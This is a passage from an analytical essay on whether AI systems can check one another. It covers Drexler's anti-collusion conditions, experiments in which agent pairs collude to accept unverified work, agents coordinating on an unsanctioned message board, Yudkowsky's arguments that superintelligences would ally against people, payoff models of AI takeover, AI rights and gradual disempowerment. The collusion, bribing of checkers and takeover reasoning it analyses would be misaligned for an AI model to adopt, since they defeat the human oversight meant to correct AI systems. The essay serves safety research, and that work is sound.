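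It acknowledges other weak points. The market is useful only if it affects the outside world, so every useful gate is also a possible way out. Agents may generate more transactions than human reviewers can examine. Somebody has to run the central directory and the circuit breakers, and a powerful company or the agents themselves could take control of them and use them against everyone else. Safety checks also take time and money, which puts careful agents at a disadvantage. The proposed remedy is a safety certificate that customers will pay extra for, but this works only if customers can tell that the certificate is reliable.

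### Karnofsky's mixed ensembles

Karnofsky's hope for AI checks and balances depends largely on rewards. In Cold Takes, he imagines one system that looks for answers people will rate highly and an auditor that looks for compelling arguments that a highly rated answer is misleading. He suggests that it may be harder for the first system to learn to fool the auditor than to fool a person, because fooling the auditor is closer to fooling a copy of itself.

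He would also include systems with deliberate limits. Some might know nothing about human psychology. Others might have aims that extend only a few hours ahead, which would keep *d* close to zero in the earlier calculation even if they remembered everything. A powerful system with a hidden aim would then have to deceive both people and a group of weaker AIs, each limited in a different way.

Karnofsky is much less confident than Drexler. He thinks AIs might eventually coordinate so well that it becomes "hopeless to use one AI to help supervise another", and that people might be unable to judge one AI's accusations against another. He also expects unlimited systems to end up more powerful and useful than limited ones. A mixed ensemble would therefore protect people mainly while developers were willing to hold back the stronger systems, though that might be long enough for safety research to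 catch up.

### How agents work in 2026

Drexler's claim that developers would naturally choose conditions that disrupt collusion has held up less well than his reasoning about why those conditions work. By 2026, agents were working in large teams, keeping records of earlier work and talking freely to one another. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a working paper promoting a blockchain system for governing agents, describes agents whose memory persists through projects lasting several weeks.

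Memory matters a great deal in the experiment that comes closest to testing Drexler's conditions. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had pairs of agents check each other's work on short computer programs. The rule was to accept a partner's work only after seeing the partner's complete test log. But the logs ran to thousands of characters and each message could hold only 200, so following the rule meant always rejecting the work. The reward favoured acceptance, because the work was usually correct. Cahyono saved the histories of 45 pairs that had begun accepting each other's work anyway, 15 from each of three models, and restarted each history with one thing changed.

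When Cahyono told the pairs that rewards had stopped, they still broke the rule together in 56, 100 or 97 percent of later rounds, depending on the model. When he wiped both agents' memories and stopped the reward, the rule-breaking ended in every pair. Deleting only part of the memory usually didn't end it.

Replacing one of the two agents with a fresh one tested the honest critic on a small scale. With the reward off, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, so the pair never colluded again, although the old agent kept breaking the rule by itself. With the reward on, newcomers learned to accept unverified work, and collusion returned within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs for one model, 15 of 15 for another and 13 of 15 for the third. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer came from a different model. An honest critic is therefore useful only if it stays honest when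 the reward is on.

These agents accepted summaries as a sensible way round a rule they couldn't follow, not as part of a plot. When Cahyono lifted the message limit and planted faulty work, the same agents read the full logs and accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. This complicates Drexler's advice about communication, because the narrow channel caused the problem. Designers should restrict what checkers can say to one another and to the systems they check, but a checker has to receive all the evidence.

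Private conversation among agents has a less certain effect. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave two members of a cooperative team a secret channel without telling them to misuse it. The pair gained an advantage over its teammates in 11 of 19 models, but chance alone would produce a gain in about half. When the experimenters told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, the figure rose to 15.

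In their simulated hospital, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies reliably got what they wanted, while coalitions of ordinary departments often failed. A large team therefore gives little protection if a conspiracy needs only the one agent that everybody else depends on. Checking agents' claims against shared records instead of trusting them significantly reduced collusion, as did auditing the secret channel.

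Designers can't count on their restrictions holding. In July 2026, some 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board while looking for ways around a hacking test, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reported that the agents were in separate sandboxes.

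Current practice clearly breaks the conditions on communication and repetition, and it breaks the one on similarity wherever a company staffs a team with copies of one model. How much of this is necessary depends on each system's job. An agent that spends three weeks on a software project needs a record of what it has done, but its reviewer can start afresh each time and read the project's files, though this takes some extra computing. An auditor looking for slow patterns, such as the trading system's small daily transfers, needs a long history, but people can supply that history as documents instead of having the auditor interact repeatedly with the system it audits.

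Much the same is true of communication between agents. Programmers on one team have to coordinate, but the agent that wrote the code doesn't need a private channel to the agent that approves it. Using copies of one model is cheaper and simpler than buying models from several builders. It becomes closer to a necessity when one model is far better than the rest, because a more varied set of critics would be weaker. Models from different builders may also be more alike than they seem.

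Limits on shared knowledge are the hardest condition to restore. Language models learn from human writing that includes discussions of how people might use AIs to watch other AIs. Developers can't easily produce a capable general model that has never encountered this idea, but they can still hide the details of a particular job, such as who the other critics are and which cases are tests.

So most of these departures are conveniences, and a company could reverse them for its checkers without changing its workers. Drexler's claim that a safe arrangement is possible still holds, but "readily" is too strong, because companies set up their agents based on convenience and cost.

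### Checkers that think about deception

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about superintelligence, doubts that such arrangements would hold among very capable systems, because he expects those systems to gain more from one another than from people. In an exchange with Drexler, he also raised an objection that applies before AIs become that capable. AIs that watch one another for deceit have to think about AIs, other minds and how to deceive. Yudkowsky would rather build an AI that has no developed skill in those subjects and thinks about a single engineering problem, such as molecular machinery, Drexler's own field. An alarm would go off if the AI began reasoning about minds at all, and its developers would abandon that whole line of research. The same alarm would go off constantly in a system of AIs that monitor one another. Yudkowsky thought the odds of survival were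 poor either way, but better with the engineering AI.

One reply is that much of the checking doesn't require reasoning about the proposer's intentions. The grid engineers needed a critic that understood keys and breakers, and it didn't matter whether the proposer was dishonest or careless. Designers could give most critics technical questions like these, and give the few that study deception no power to act.

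Yudkowsky's alternative is also probably no longer available. Companies now train language models on countless stories about liars, so an alarm for thoughts about other minds would go off from the start. But knowing about deception is different from practising it, so the objection still has some force. Training a system to catch clever lies probably also teaches it what a clever lie looks like. Karnofsky acknowledges a related danger, that audits may unintentionally train the audited systems to deceive human auditors. Anyone using Drexler's design therefore has reason to train as few specialists in deception as possible.

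### Pairs and large ensembles

A middle position came out of the discussion of the Open Agency Architecture, a safety plan somewhat like Drexler's. On this view, Drexler is right that designers can make collusion very unlikely, but only with large ensembles and careful work. In an unconstrained game between two players, such as a debate between two AIs, collusion probably approaches certainty as the players become superintelligent.

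Drexler can accept most of this, because an unconstrained pair does not meet several of his conditions. There are only two systems, they may well be copies, and they can see each other's moves. Cahyono's pairs came to collude at a far lower level of ability, although their reward encouraged it. The evidence that using more systems helps is weaker. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found, in Cahyono's summary, that adding sellers to a market reduced collusion among AI agents, but not steadily. That experiment was about prices, and its agents were far from superintelligent.

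The same discussion described a way to depend less on the critics' honesty. Some search programs use guesses to decide where to look next, then check every candidate answer by fixed rules. A bad guess slows the program down but can't make it accept a wrong answer. If AIs supply only the guesses, they can do little by colluding except slow the search. The grid operator could use this method to prove that no single key opens every breaker, but before using it to check whether a plan is good for the people who depend on the grid, someone would have to define exactly what "good" means.

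## The case that capable AI systems would side with one another

Drexler's design depends on controlling what AI systems know and what they can say to each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks this control stops working once the systems are clever enough, because each can then work out, without asking, what deal the others would accept. He made this argument in two points of *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone.

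Point 34 concerns a world with humanity and twenty superintelligences that have different goals. Yudkowsky thinks the "natural and obvious equilibrium" is for the superintelligences to cooperate with one another but not with people, even if they don't dislike people. Each can reason reliably about the others' code, so it knows what it will get in return for keeping its side of a deal. People can't reason about a superintelligence's code this way, so they can't take part in these deals.

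Point 35 applies this to checkers. Suppose a system that secretly wants to make as many staples as possible designs some nanotechnology, and its developers ask a second system, which secretly wants paperclips, to look for flaws. The staples system can commit itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its design through, so the developers can't rely on the systems' different goals to keep them from helping each other. The staples system doesn't need to know what the checker wants. The checker only has to verify the commitment, which Yudkowsky thinks a human-level mind couldn't do. He also gives a cruder version, in which the designer hides the code for a third superintelligence inside its design. A superhuman checker could read that code and see that the third system would divide the universe between the other two.

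This avoids several of Drexler's conditions. The two systems need no private channel, because the offer is in the design, which the developers deliver. They also need no shared history or later dealings. However, Yudkowsky's example has only one checker. Point 35 is a good argument against using one untrusted superintelligence to check another, but it is weaker against a large and varied ensemble, where a single report can ruin the plan.

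Yudkowsky and Drexler argued in 2022 about whether capable AI systems would side with one another. Yudkowsky said that if twenty entities much smarter than people would all do better by cooperating than by betraying each other, people shouldn't expect to be able to make them choose betrayal. He suggested that each AI might consider the range of minds it could be dealing with, estimate how far they would cooperate, and cooperate itself if the estimate is high enough.

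Drexler answered that this had no bearing on what he was proposing. He repeated Christiano's complaint about implicit assumptions, and said that anyone who wants to dismiss a whole family of promising approaches needs something close to a theorem. Yudkowsky didn't expect such a theorem to exist. He agreed that among all possible minds there must be some set of twenty superintelligences in which one would betray the rest. But he said developers can't choose freely from all possible minds, and have to take what training gives them. He could also believe that fairly weak AIs would fail to cooperate, but he didn't see how people could use weak AIs to save themselves from stronger ones six months later. Drexler answered that people could use the weak AIs to build defences first.

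So they disagree less about whether collusion is inevitable in principle than about which systems people will have, and when.

### When an alliance pays

A simple example can meet Drexler's request for explicit assumptions. Suppose two AIs with different goals each value control of everything at 1 and defeat at 0. Each values life under human rule at 0.1, since people let them use some resources for their own purposes. If the two ally against people, they succeed with probability *q* and split control equally, so the alliance is worth 0.5*q* to each. This is better than accepting human rule if *q* is more than 0.2, so even an alliance with a 25% chance of success would be worth joining.

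The threshold depends heavily on how well the AIs already live. If life under human rule is worth 0.3 to each AI, joining the alliance is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 60 percent. If life under human rule is worth 0.5, joining isn't worthwhile even if success is certain.

With more AIs, each would get a smaller share of resources after a takeover, but each also has a smaller share now. If people let AIs have a fifth of all resources, and each AI values resources in proportion to their amount, then each of *n* AIs has 0.2/*n* today and would have 1/*n* after a takeover. The threshold for *q*, the chance that a takeover succeeds, is therefore 0.2 for any *n*. Adding AIs matters mainly through its effect on *q*, which could go either way, because each new AI is both another ally and another possible informer.

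In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky considers the objection that nobody could bring down civilisation if many companies and governments had AI. He calls this a reasonable objection to many horror stories, but not if AIs have goals that conflict with people's and are willing to coordinate. In that case, "what matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans", so a balance of power among the AIs would not protect people.

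He supports this with a rough calculation. Suppose it takes 10<sup>30</sup> computer operations to train the first human-level AI and 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second to run it. The hardware that trained it could then run it for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds in total, or about 300 million years, so the developer could run about 300 million copies for a year. That is between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population, before the copies have earned any money to rent more computers. The inputs come from a speculative forecast and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but even then, AIs no cleverer than people could come to outnumber them.

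Karnofsky's essay starts from the premise that the AIs coordinate "for some weird reason". The calculation doesn't show that they would ally, and he doesn't claim it does. A footnote suggests that they could coordinate by opening email accounts and writing to each other. One reply is that the AIs' owners could also read the emails, and that a person could pose as an AI to find out the plan.

That reply matters because an AI deciding whether to plot doesn't know whether the other will join. Suppose the other joins with probability *p* and otherwise reports the plot, which then fails. The alliance is now worth 0.5*pq*. If *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.6, that is 0.15, more than the 0.1 from staying put. But if people reward loyal AIs so that staying put is worth 0.2, the plot is no longer worth starting. Fake conspirators and real informers both lower *p*. Yudkowsky in effect argues that *p* will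 be close to 1 among superintelligences because each can predict the others.

### Opposed goals

If two AIs' goals are strictly opposed, so that any gain for one is an equal loss for the other, they cannot both benefit from an alliance. For example, if one AI wants as many paperclips as possible and the other wants as few as possible, any deal that the first prefers to human rule leaves the second worse off than human rule would.

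Having different goals isn't enough to stop two AIs from siding with one another. One participant in the 2022 discussion argued that any two AIs with plans for remaking the universe are already in a zero-sum fight, since only one can have it. But an AI that wants to make staples and one that wants to make paperclips would both rather toss a coin for the universe than have people switch them both off. If getting the universe is worth 1 to each, the coin toss is worth 0.5 and being switched off is worth 0, so they have a common interest against anyone who might switch them off.

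Yudkowsky accepts that exactly opposed goals could give an AI a reason to defect, but thinks that producing them would take far more control over AIs' goals than current training provides. Others replied that it is easy to reverse a goal in training by rewarding one system for whatever lowers the other's reward. This reverses the reward, but a misaligned system may not want what the reward measured. Two systems with opposite rewards could both come to want more computing power or fewer inspections, which would again give them a reason to collude. Opposed rewards, which Drexler recommends, probably reduce the gain from collusion but can't be relied on to remove it.

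### Programs that read each other

Yudkowsky's talk of verified commitments has some mathematics behind it, which begins with the *prisoner's dilemma*. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, so two rational players who meet only once both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

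In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz kept the same game but had the players submit programs to choose for them, each able to read the other's text first. Consider a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. They cooperate in a single meeting, with no threat of later punishment. But a program that differs by one space fails the test, even if it would behave identically.

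Bárász, LaVictoire and others removed this weakness in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which Yudkowsky and Christiano co-wrote. Their simplest program, FairBot, looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, even though this looks circular because each one's cooperation depends on the other's. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that each can find the proof it needs.

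If there were a proof that two FairBots both cooperate, each could prove that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate. A proof of the statement "both cooperate" would therefore make the statement true, and this fact can be proved from the two programs' code. Löb's theorem says that whenever a formal system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, it can prove the statement. So the proof exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate. They can be written quite differently, and neither can be exploited, because a FairBot defects unless it has a proof that the other program cooperates. PrudentBot, another program in the same paper, also cooperates with FairBots but exploits programs that would cooperate with anyone.

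This helps explain point 34. A person has no source code to show, so a program that cooperates only when it has proof that the other side will cooperate will defect against people, however sincere they are.

Trained neural networks aren't much like FairBot, though. FairBot's behaviour follows from a few lines of text, while a language model's comes from billions of numbers set by training, and nobody knows how to prove what such a model will do across the range of situations an alliance would involve. *AGI Ruin* itself describes the matrices inside GPT-3 as opaque. An AI would also need evidence that the numbers it has been shown are the ones running on the other machine, and that the other AI's owner won't soon retrain it.

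Copies of one model can cooperate more easily. If they know that they are copies, they can use something like Tennenholtz's simple test instead of proofs, although differences in their instructions and memories could still make them behave differently. Copies are also likely to share any unintended goal, so they may have little to bargain about.

Much more capable AIs might find ways round the opacity. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on decision theory, argued in 2019 that AIs will probably be able to coordinate more easily and with more trust than people can, for instance by merging into a single agent with their combined goals. An AI that values staples and one that values paperclips could jointly build a successor that values both equally, inspect it as they build it, and hand it everything they own. People couldn't join such a merger, because they can't yet write down their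 values in a form that anyone could build into a machine.

To merge by building a joint successor, the AIs would first have to solve alignment for themselves, and early capable systems may be no better at that than people are. They also can't build the successor openly while people are watching and can still shut them down. So when they have to decide whether to ally, they have only a promise to build it later, and they would have to trust each other to keep that promise, even though the merger is meant to replace trust.

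### Rival owners and hidden code

In a multipolar world, the owners of AIs have good reasons to keep other owners' AIs from inspecting their own. A bank won't let a trading firm's AI examine the bank's model in detail, because the model is worth a lot of money and anyone who can examine it can look for ways to attack it. But the bank has strong reasons to examine its own model and to pay for the best tools available. On this view, an AI's overseers will be able to use any method for reading its goals well before its potential allies can.

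Many methods that might let AIs trust each other would also help people trust AIs. If an AI that wants to make staples can prove its goal to one that wants to make paperclips, its developers might be able to use the same kind of proof. This weakens the case for scenarios in which AIs coordinate easily while people find alignment impossible, but it probably doesn't rule them out. Some methods may work only for a mind that can follow very long arguments about code, and an AI might smuggle out a copy of itself for a partner to inspect. As AIs improve, their owners will also depend on other AIs to run the inspection tools, and those AIs might be colluding too.

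AIs might also predict each other without reading any code. If two copies of one system separately face the same choice, each can be sure that the other will choose as it does, so it can reason that if it cooperates, both will. Some decision theorists think this would extend to superintelligences with different origins, because reasoners become more alike as they get better at reasoning. The AIs could then conspire without communicating. People would be left out because they reason too differently.

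This is plausible for exact copies in matching situations, but much more speculative for different systems. Two excellent reasoners can still have different information, different prospects under human rule and different estimates of *q*, so one may accept a bargain that the other considers too risky. An AI that relied on this reasoning would also be risking its existence on the assumption that other systems would decide as it does, which it had never been able to test.

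### Why the weaker party gets left out

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, accepts most of these arguments but thinks they are unnecessary, because powerful groups that hate each other already manage to exploit weaker ones. Oligarchs who fear each other still live off the same population, and European states that had fought for centuries divided much of Africa among themselves. Ruthenis thinks this happens because the powerful can communicate with each other faster and more fully than with the weak.

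He illustrates this with a tribe whose land two industrial nations both want. The nations hate each other far more than they dislike the tribe, so a clever member of the tribe offers to lead one nation's people into a trap in exchange for the other's protection. The second nation takes the offer seriously, but its diplomats meet their rivals many times between meetings with the tribe. In one of those meetings, they hint at the tribe's offer to win a point on another issue. The rivals become suspicious, which makes the trap less likely to work and the offer less valuable. After a few more meetings, the rivals know roughly what the tribe is planning, and they make a counter-offer involving trade and treaties that the tribe has never heard of. The tribe loses because it had fewer chances to bargain, even though neither nation felt any loyalty to the other.

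If a person promises an AI extra computing power for reporting its rivals, the rivals could make it a better offer, and could improve that offer a thousand times before the person has read their first message.

The historical record is mixed. Siam, now Thailand, kept its independence in the nineteenth century while Britain took Burma and France took Indochina. It had skilled diplomats, and both empires saw some advantage in a buffer between them. People might survive among rival AIs for similar reasons, if each AI would rather leave some territory or equipment in human hands than let another AI have it. The precedent isn't very comforting, though, because Siam had to give up large territories to both empires.

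Ruthenis's argument also depends on who controls communication between the AIs. In Drexler's arrangement, checkers can't talk to each other, and each one reports only to people. People can then communicate more with each AI than the AIs can with one another, which reverses the tribe's position. In an open economy where agents constantly negotiate with other agents, nobody has restricted communication in this way, and the argument applies fully. It is therefore a better objection to relying on rival AIs in society than to using checkers inside one organisation.

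*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a more optimistic view. It claims that power-seeking agents with different goals overwhelmingly settle into mutual benefit, avoidance of conflict or indifference. But if so, AIs will tend to settle with each other too, and their settlement need not include people. Indifference can also be fatal to the weaker side when the stronger one wants its land.

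### Betrayal among allies

In the payoff example, the prospect of a later fight between the AIs makes an alliance against people less attractive but hardly rules it out. Many people expect it to keep such alliances from forming, because each AI would have to share the world with another that wants all of it. But even if the two allies are sure to fight after their victory, and each has an even chance of winning everything, the prize is still worth 0.5 to each on average. If the fight destroys 40 percent of the prize, the alliance is worth 0.3*q* to each, and *q* has to exceed one third instead of one fifth for joining to be worthwhile.

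The fear of betrayal matters much more to a weak ally than to a strong one. For an AI with a 10 percent chance of winning the later fight, the alliance has an expected value of at most 0.1, even if the takeover is certain to succeed, so the AI gains nothing by joining. It will join only if the stronger AI can bind itself to share, which is why verified commitments are so important to Yudkowsky's argument. If AIs can't make such commitments, people should try hardest to recruit the weaker ones as informers.

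Changes in strength make promises harder to keep. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses a standard theory from political science that treats war as a failure of bargaining. War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some division that both would prefer to fighting. They fight anyway if they disagree about who would win, or if they can't trust each other to keep a deal. A side whose power is growing is harder to trust, because it will be able to demand better terms later. Goldstein applies this theory to bargains between AIs and people, but it also applies to bargains among AIs. If one AI is improving every week, its allies should expect it to ask for a larger share as it gets stronger.

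Another of Goldstein's causes of war, the lack of shared limits on fighting, may be weaker among AIs than between AIs and people. Enemies often limit a war by respecting obvious lines, such as borders or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. AIs may have no cities, territory or civilians, so they would share few such lines with people. They would have more in common with one another, and might find it easier to agree on limits to their own conflicts.

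Betrayal between AI systems protects people only if it comes early enough. The Soviet Union and the Western powers distrusted each other throughout the Second World War and became open rivals soon afterwards, but their alliance lasted until Germany had surrendered. An AI that plans to betray its partner likewise has a reason to wait until people have lost.

Partly aligned AIs are a better hope. If an AI cares somewhat about people, life under human rule may be worth 0.6 to it, so no equal split of the world will tempt it, whatever the odds of success. Some participants in the 2022 discussion expected training to produce at least a few such AIs, and thought they might gather others into a coalition that included people. This is possible, but only if alignment has partly succeeded and the partly aligned AIs are strong enough, or well enough placed, that the others can't win without them.

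### Paying AIs to keep the peace

Since the threshold rises with the value of life under human rule, people could try to raise that value instead of setting AIs against each other. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. They start from a game between people and AIs in which each side either attacks or leaves the other alone. For people, attacking includes shutting an AI down or retraining it.

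| | AIs attack | AIs leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | 5,000 to people, 0 to AIs |
| **People leave AIs alone** | 0 to people, 5,000 to AIs | 3,000 each |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. A law that only forbids people to delete AIs wouldn't change much, because people would lose something by keeping it and AIs would expect them to repeal it. A contract not to attack wouldn't work either, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts can enforce small contracts. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and each side might gain 3. Attacking a peaceful partner brings 5,000 once and ends all trade, so peace yields more after 1,667 exchanges.

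Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and suggest that it would generally just mean more exchanges before peace becomes the better choice. That is true only for a patient AI. If *d* is the AI's patience, as it was for Drexler's critics, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. At 0.999, trading forever is worth 3,000 and the AI does better by attacking. With one exchange a day, the proposal therefore depends on the AI discounting the future by less than about 20 percent a year. This may well hold for an AI with long-term goals, and more frequent or more valuable trade would make the condition easier to meet.

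Even with enough patience, peace isn't guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and think granting the rights would help by showing AIs which choice people intend to make.

Salib and Goldstein also give an example of the room for a deal. If war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40 percent from fighting, and peace leaves the remaining 20 percent to bargain over. The terms depend heavily on those odds. If AIs acting together had a 90 percent chance of winning, they could expect 72 percent from fighting, and people would have to leave them at least that much. If the AIs were certain to win, people could keep only the fifth that a war would destroy. Trade adds to what can be shared by creating wealth that wouldn't exist without people, and Salib and Goldstein,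 like Foresight Institute, think comparative advantage could keep it worthwhile even when AIs are better at every task. They accept that this fails if people use up something AIs need more, such as energy, or if an AI becomes so powerful that it can win while losing almost nothing.

Salib and Goldstein's model treats all AIs as a single player, partly because they think copies with identical goals, if they can coordinate, are best seen as one decision-maker. Their proposal to give AIs rights therefore doesn't need AIs to restrain each other, and it could still work if Yudkowsky is right that they would side with one another. But they also warn that if an AI could easily coordinate with many copies of itself, rights might no longer give it a reason to keep the peace. They would therefore deny AIs any right to reproduce, improve themselves or keep their activities private.

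Those limits are needed because property makes AIs stronger as well as more contented. In the earlier example, suppose rights raise the value of life under human rule from 0.1 to 0.3 for each of two AIs. Rebellion is now worth it to them only if their alliance has more than a 60 percent chance of success, up from 20 percent. If their chance is 30 percent, they have reason to rebel before they get rights but not immediately after. If the wealth they then accumulate raises their chance to 70 percent, they have reason to rebel again. Salib and Goldstein answer that without rights the conflict would have come at once, and that the law could fine AIs for buying weapons or political influence and make them disclose how they use their computing power. To enforce such rules, someone must detect violations, including those by an AI allied with some of its auditors.

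## The case that a balance among AI systems would not protect people

AI systems could successfully restrain one another and never ally against people, and people could still end up badly off. In the twenty-system case, the other nineteen could stop the trading system every time without checking whether anyone was still growing food.

This objection is to the last of the five assumptions, that the checkers' actions protect people. Its supporters describe three ways the assumption could fail. Competition could eliminate AIs that spend resources on people, firms following ordinary incentives could push people out of decisions, or AIs could harm people while fighting each other.

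### Selection among AIs

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives an early version of this argument. In its scenario, companies give their AI agents goals along with constraints such as "don't break the law", and some less responsible companies change this to "don't get caught breaking the law". An AI with the looser rule has all the options of one with the stricter rule and a few more, so it tends to do better. Other companies then copy it, and law-breaking AIs could become common even if no one wants them.

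Peer checking might help there, since rivals could catch the lawbreaker. It doesn't help when an AI is at a disadvantage because it looks after people. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, who also sees advantages in a world of many AIs, argued in 2026 that even a well-aligned population could drift out of alignment. An AI that puts everything into growth will outgrow one that sets some resources aside for people. The AIs' opinions might also change at random as they learn from one another, and almost any such change would take them further from what people want.

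The speed of this process depends on how much the AIs spend on people. Suppose two AIs of equal size earn 10 percent a year, and one reinvests everything while the other spends 5 percent of its earnings on people. After a century, the first is about 1.6 times as large as the second. If the second spends half its earnings on people, the first ends up about a hundred times as large. Selection is therefore a serious threat if looking after people is expensive. Looking after people might take a tiny share of earnings in a huge future economy, yet greatly slow an AI's growth early on, when waiting for human approval delays every decision.

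Hendrycks expects selection to be quick, because millions or billions of AI generations could pass in one human lifetime. At present, training a successor commonly takes three to six months, which allows only 20 to 40 generations in a decade. Companies can change an AI's instructions much faster. They also mostly copy AIs that human customers will pay for, so selection still partly favours AIs that serve people. That would end if people were no longer the main customers.

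### How people could lose their place

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people could lose protection even if every AI does what its owner asks. Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the US economy, and about 60 percent of the country's income goes to workers. People can buy things mainly because firms need their work. Governments similarly need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, as they did in Madison's time. If AIs do all this work, firms and governments lose much of their reason to look after people. Competition pushes firms in this direction, because managers who keep people involved lose business to those who don't.

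Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms can influence the governments that might restrain them, and that both can influence the public opinion that might restrain governments. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money to shape both laws and public attitudes for decades. Remedies can also create new problems. If a government taxes AI companies to support everyone else, people come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Governments funded by oil revenue already need less from their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

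*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) compares this kind of process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it doesn't matter who is in front. Similarly, if one company stops automating, its competitors carry on. In the paper's "Production Web" story, automated companies trade more and more with each other until they use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need. In one version, regulators demand detailed reports on what the companies are doing, but the outcome is the same because countries with looser rules attract the companies, and stricter countries either give in or fall behind.

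### Twelve honest firms

Suppose twelve automated firms supply a country with food, fertiliser, power, buildings and computing. Their AIs audit one another well enough that no firm hides money, steals computing time or lies about its products.

At first the economy produces 100 units a year and people buy 70 of them, using 60 from wages and 10 from dividends and benefits. Over the next ten years, firms replace most of their workers and output rises to 400. Wages fall to 20, but dividends and benefits rise to 60, so people can buy 80 units. Most people are a little better off and few complain, though the share of output they buy has fallen from 70 percent to 20 percent. The firms reinvest nearly all their profits, because those that pay out more grow more slowly.

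A power company then offers three times the grain company's rent for a valley, where it wants to build solar panels to run data centres. The auditors confirm that the landlord owns the land and that the power company can pay. Similar deals follow in other valleys, and the price of food triples. The fertiliser company loses orders and switches to making chemicals for chip factories. After twenty years, output is 1,600 and people still have 80 to spend, but that buys much less food than 70 did at the start. The firm that made parts for the towns' water pumps has closed because it had too few customers.

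The grain company's AI sees the danger and starts selling food below the market price. Its profits fall and investors leave. The auditors also report the discount, because giving away the company's income without the owners' consent looks like the fraud they are meant to catch. The grain company stops the discount and gives up more of its fields, even though no AI has lied, stolen or conspired.

### Who owns the firms

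But if people own all twelve firms, they have a claim on most of the 1,600 units and can outbid the power company for the valley. An AI that served its shareholders would tell the board that food was running short and ask what to do. So the example can end as it does only if the AIs have stopped serving their owners, which is ordinary misalignment, or if the owners can't or won't use their power.

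Owners might give up that power gradually. A board that reviews its AI's decisions every week competes with boards that let their AIs act immediately. It may cut the reviews to keep up, even if the AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. All the boards might prefer to slow down together, but they would need an agreement or a law to do it.

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Millidge doubts that people would remain the owners of capital, because independent AIs would keep and invest some of the value they created. If 1 percent of ownership passed to AIs in each round of growth, the human share would fall to half after 69 rounds and to a tenth after about 230. Millidge thinks existing owners probably capture less than half of new value today. If the human share halved each round, it would be below 1 percent after seven rounds.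 He compares people to the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital when the Industrial Revolution began and lost its dominance within one or two centuries.

A shrinking share of the economy needn't make people poor. If the economy doubled in each round and 1 percent of the human share leaked away, human wealth would still grow by 98 percent per round. Millidge expects living standards to rise for some time while human power declines. The twelve-firm example is worse because the price of food rises faster than people's income. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay argues that a peaceful decline in the human share is much less troubling if AIs deserve to control the future as human children do. That may be a fair answer about the distant future, but it doesn't address the problem of people being unable to afford food.

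Laws could stop AIs from owning anything, so that humans owned everything, but there might not be many owners. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expects that without heavy taxes on capital, nearly everything would eventually belong to the richest families that saved the most. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no stocks, and about a quarter of Americans have no wealth. Ownership therefore protects people who own a lot, provided they can still overrule the AIs that manage their companies. Everyone else needs enough political power to tax these large owners.

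### Law that covers people too

The economist Robin Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, compares planning for the arrival of very capable AIs to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell and need the locals to respect property, but don't much need them to share their values. Hanson thinks people could live comfortably on their savings if AIs keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects people. His *Seek Peace, Not Values* adds that interest rates have long been high and wages are far above subsistence, so modest savings today could support many descendants.

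This reply has the advantage of not requiring people to remain useful, but it assumes that AIs can't easily exclude people from the law's protection. An AI that seized a person's farm might make other AIs fear for their own property, but only if they thought they could be next. In the nineteenth century, the United States protected settlers' property while forcing Native American nations off their land, and most settlers had no reason to expect the same treatment. AIs could distinguish themselves from people as clearly as settlers distinguished themselves from Native Americans.

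Even a law that everyone obeys may not protect people. All the sales in the twelve-firm example were legal, and savings protect people only if they keep up with the price of food and land. The law also has to define harm. Heat from enough computers could make the Earth too warm for people, even though no single AI would have caused much of the warming. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects that people would be far better off with AIs that wanted to please them than with AIs that merely traded with them. This is true, but law would still be a useful fallback if nobody could be sure of building such AIs.

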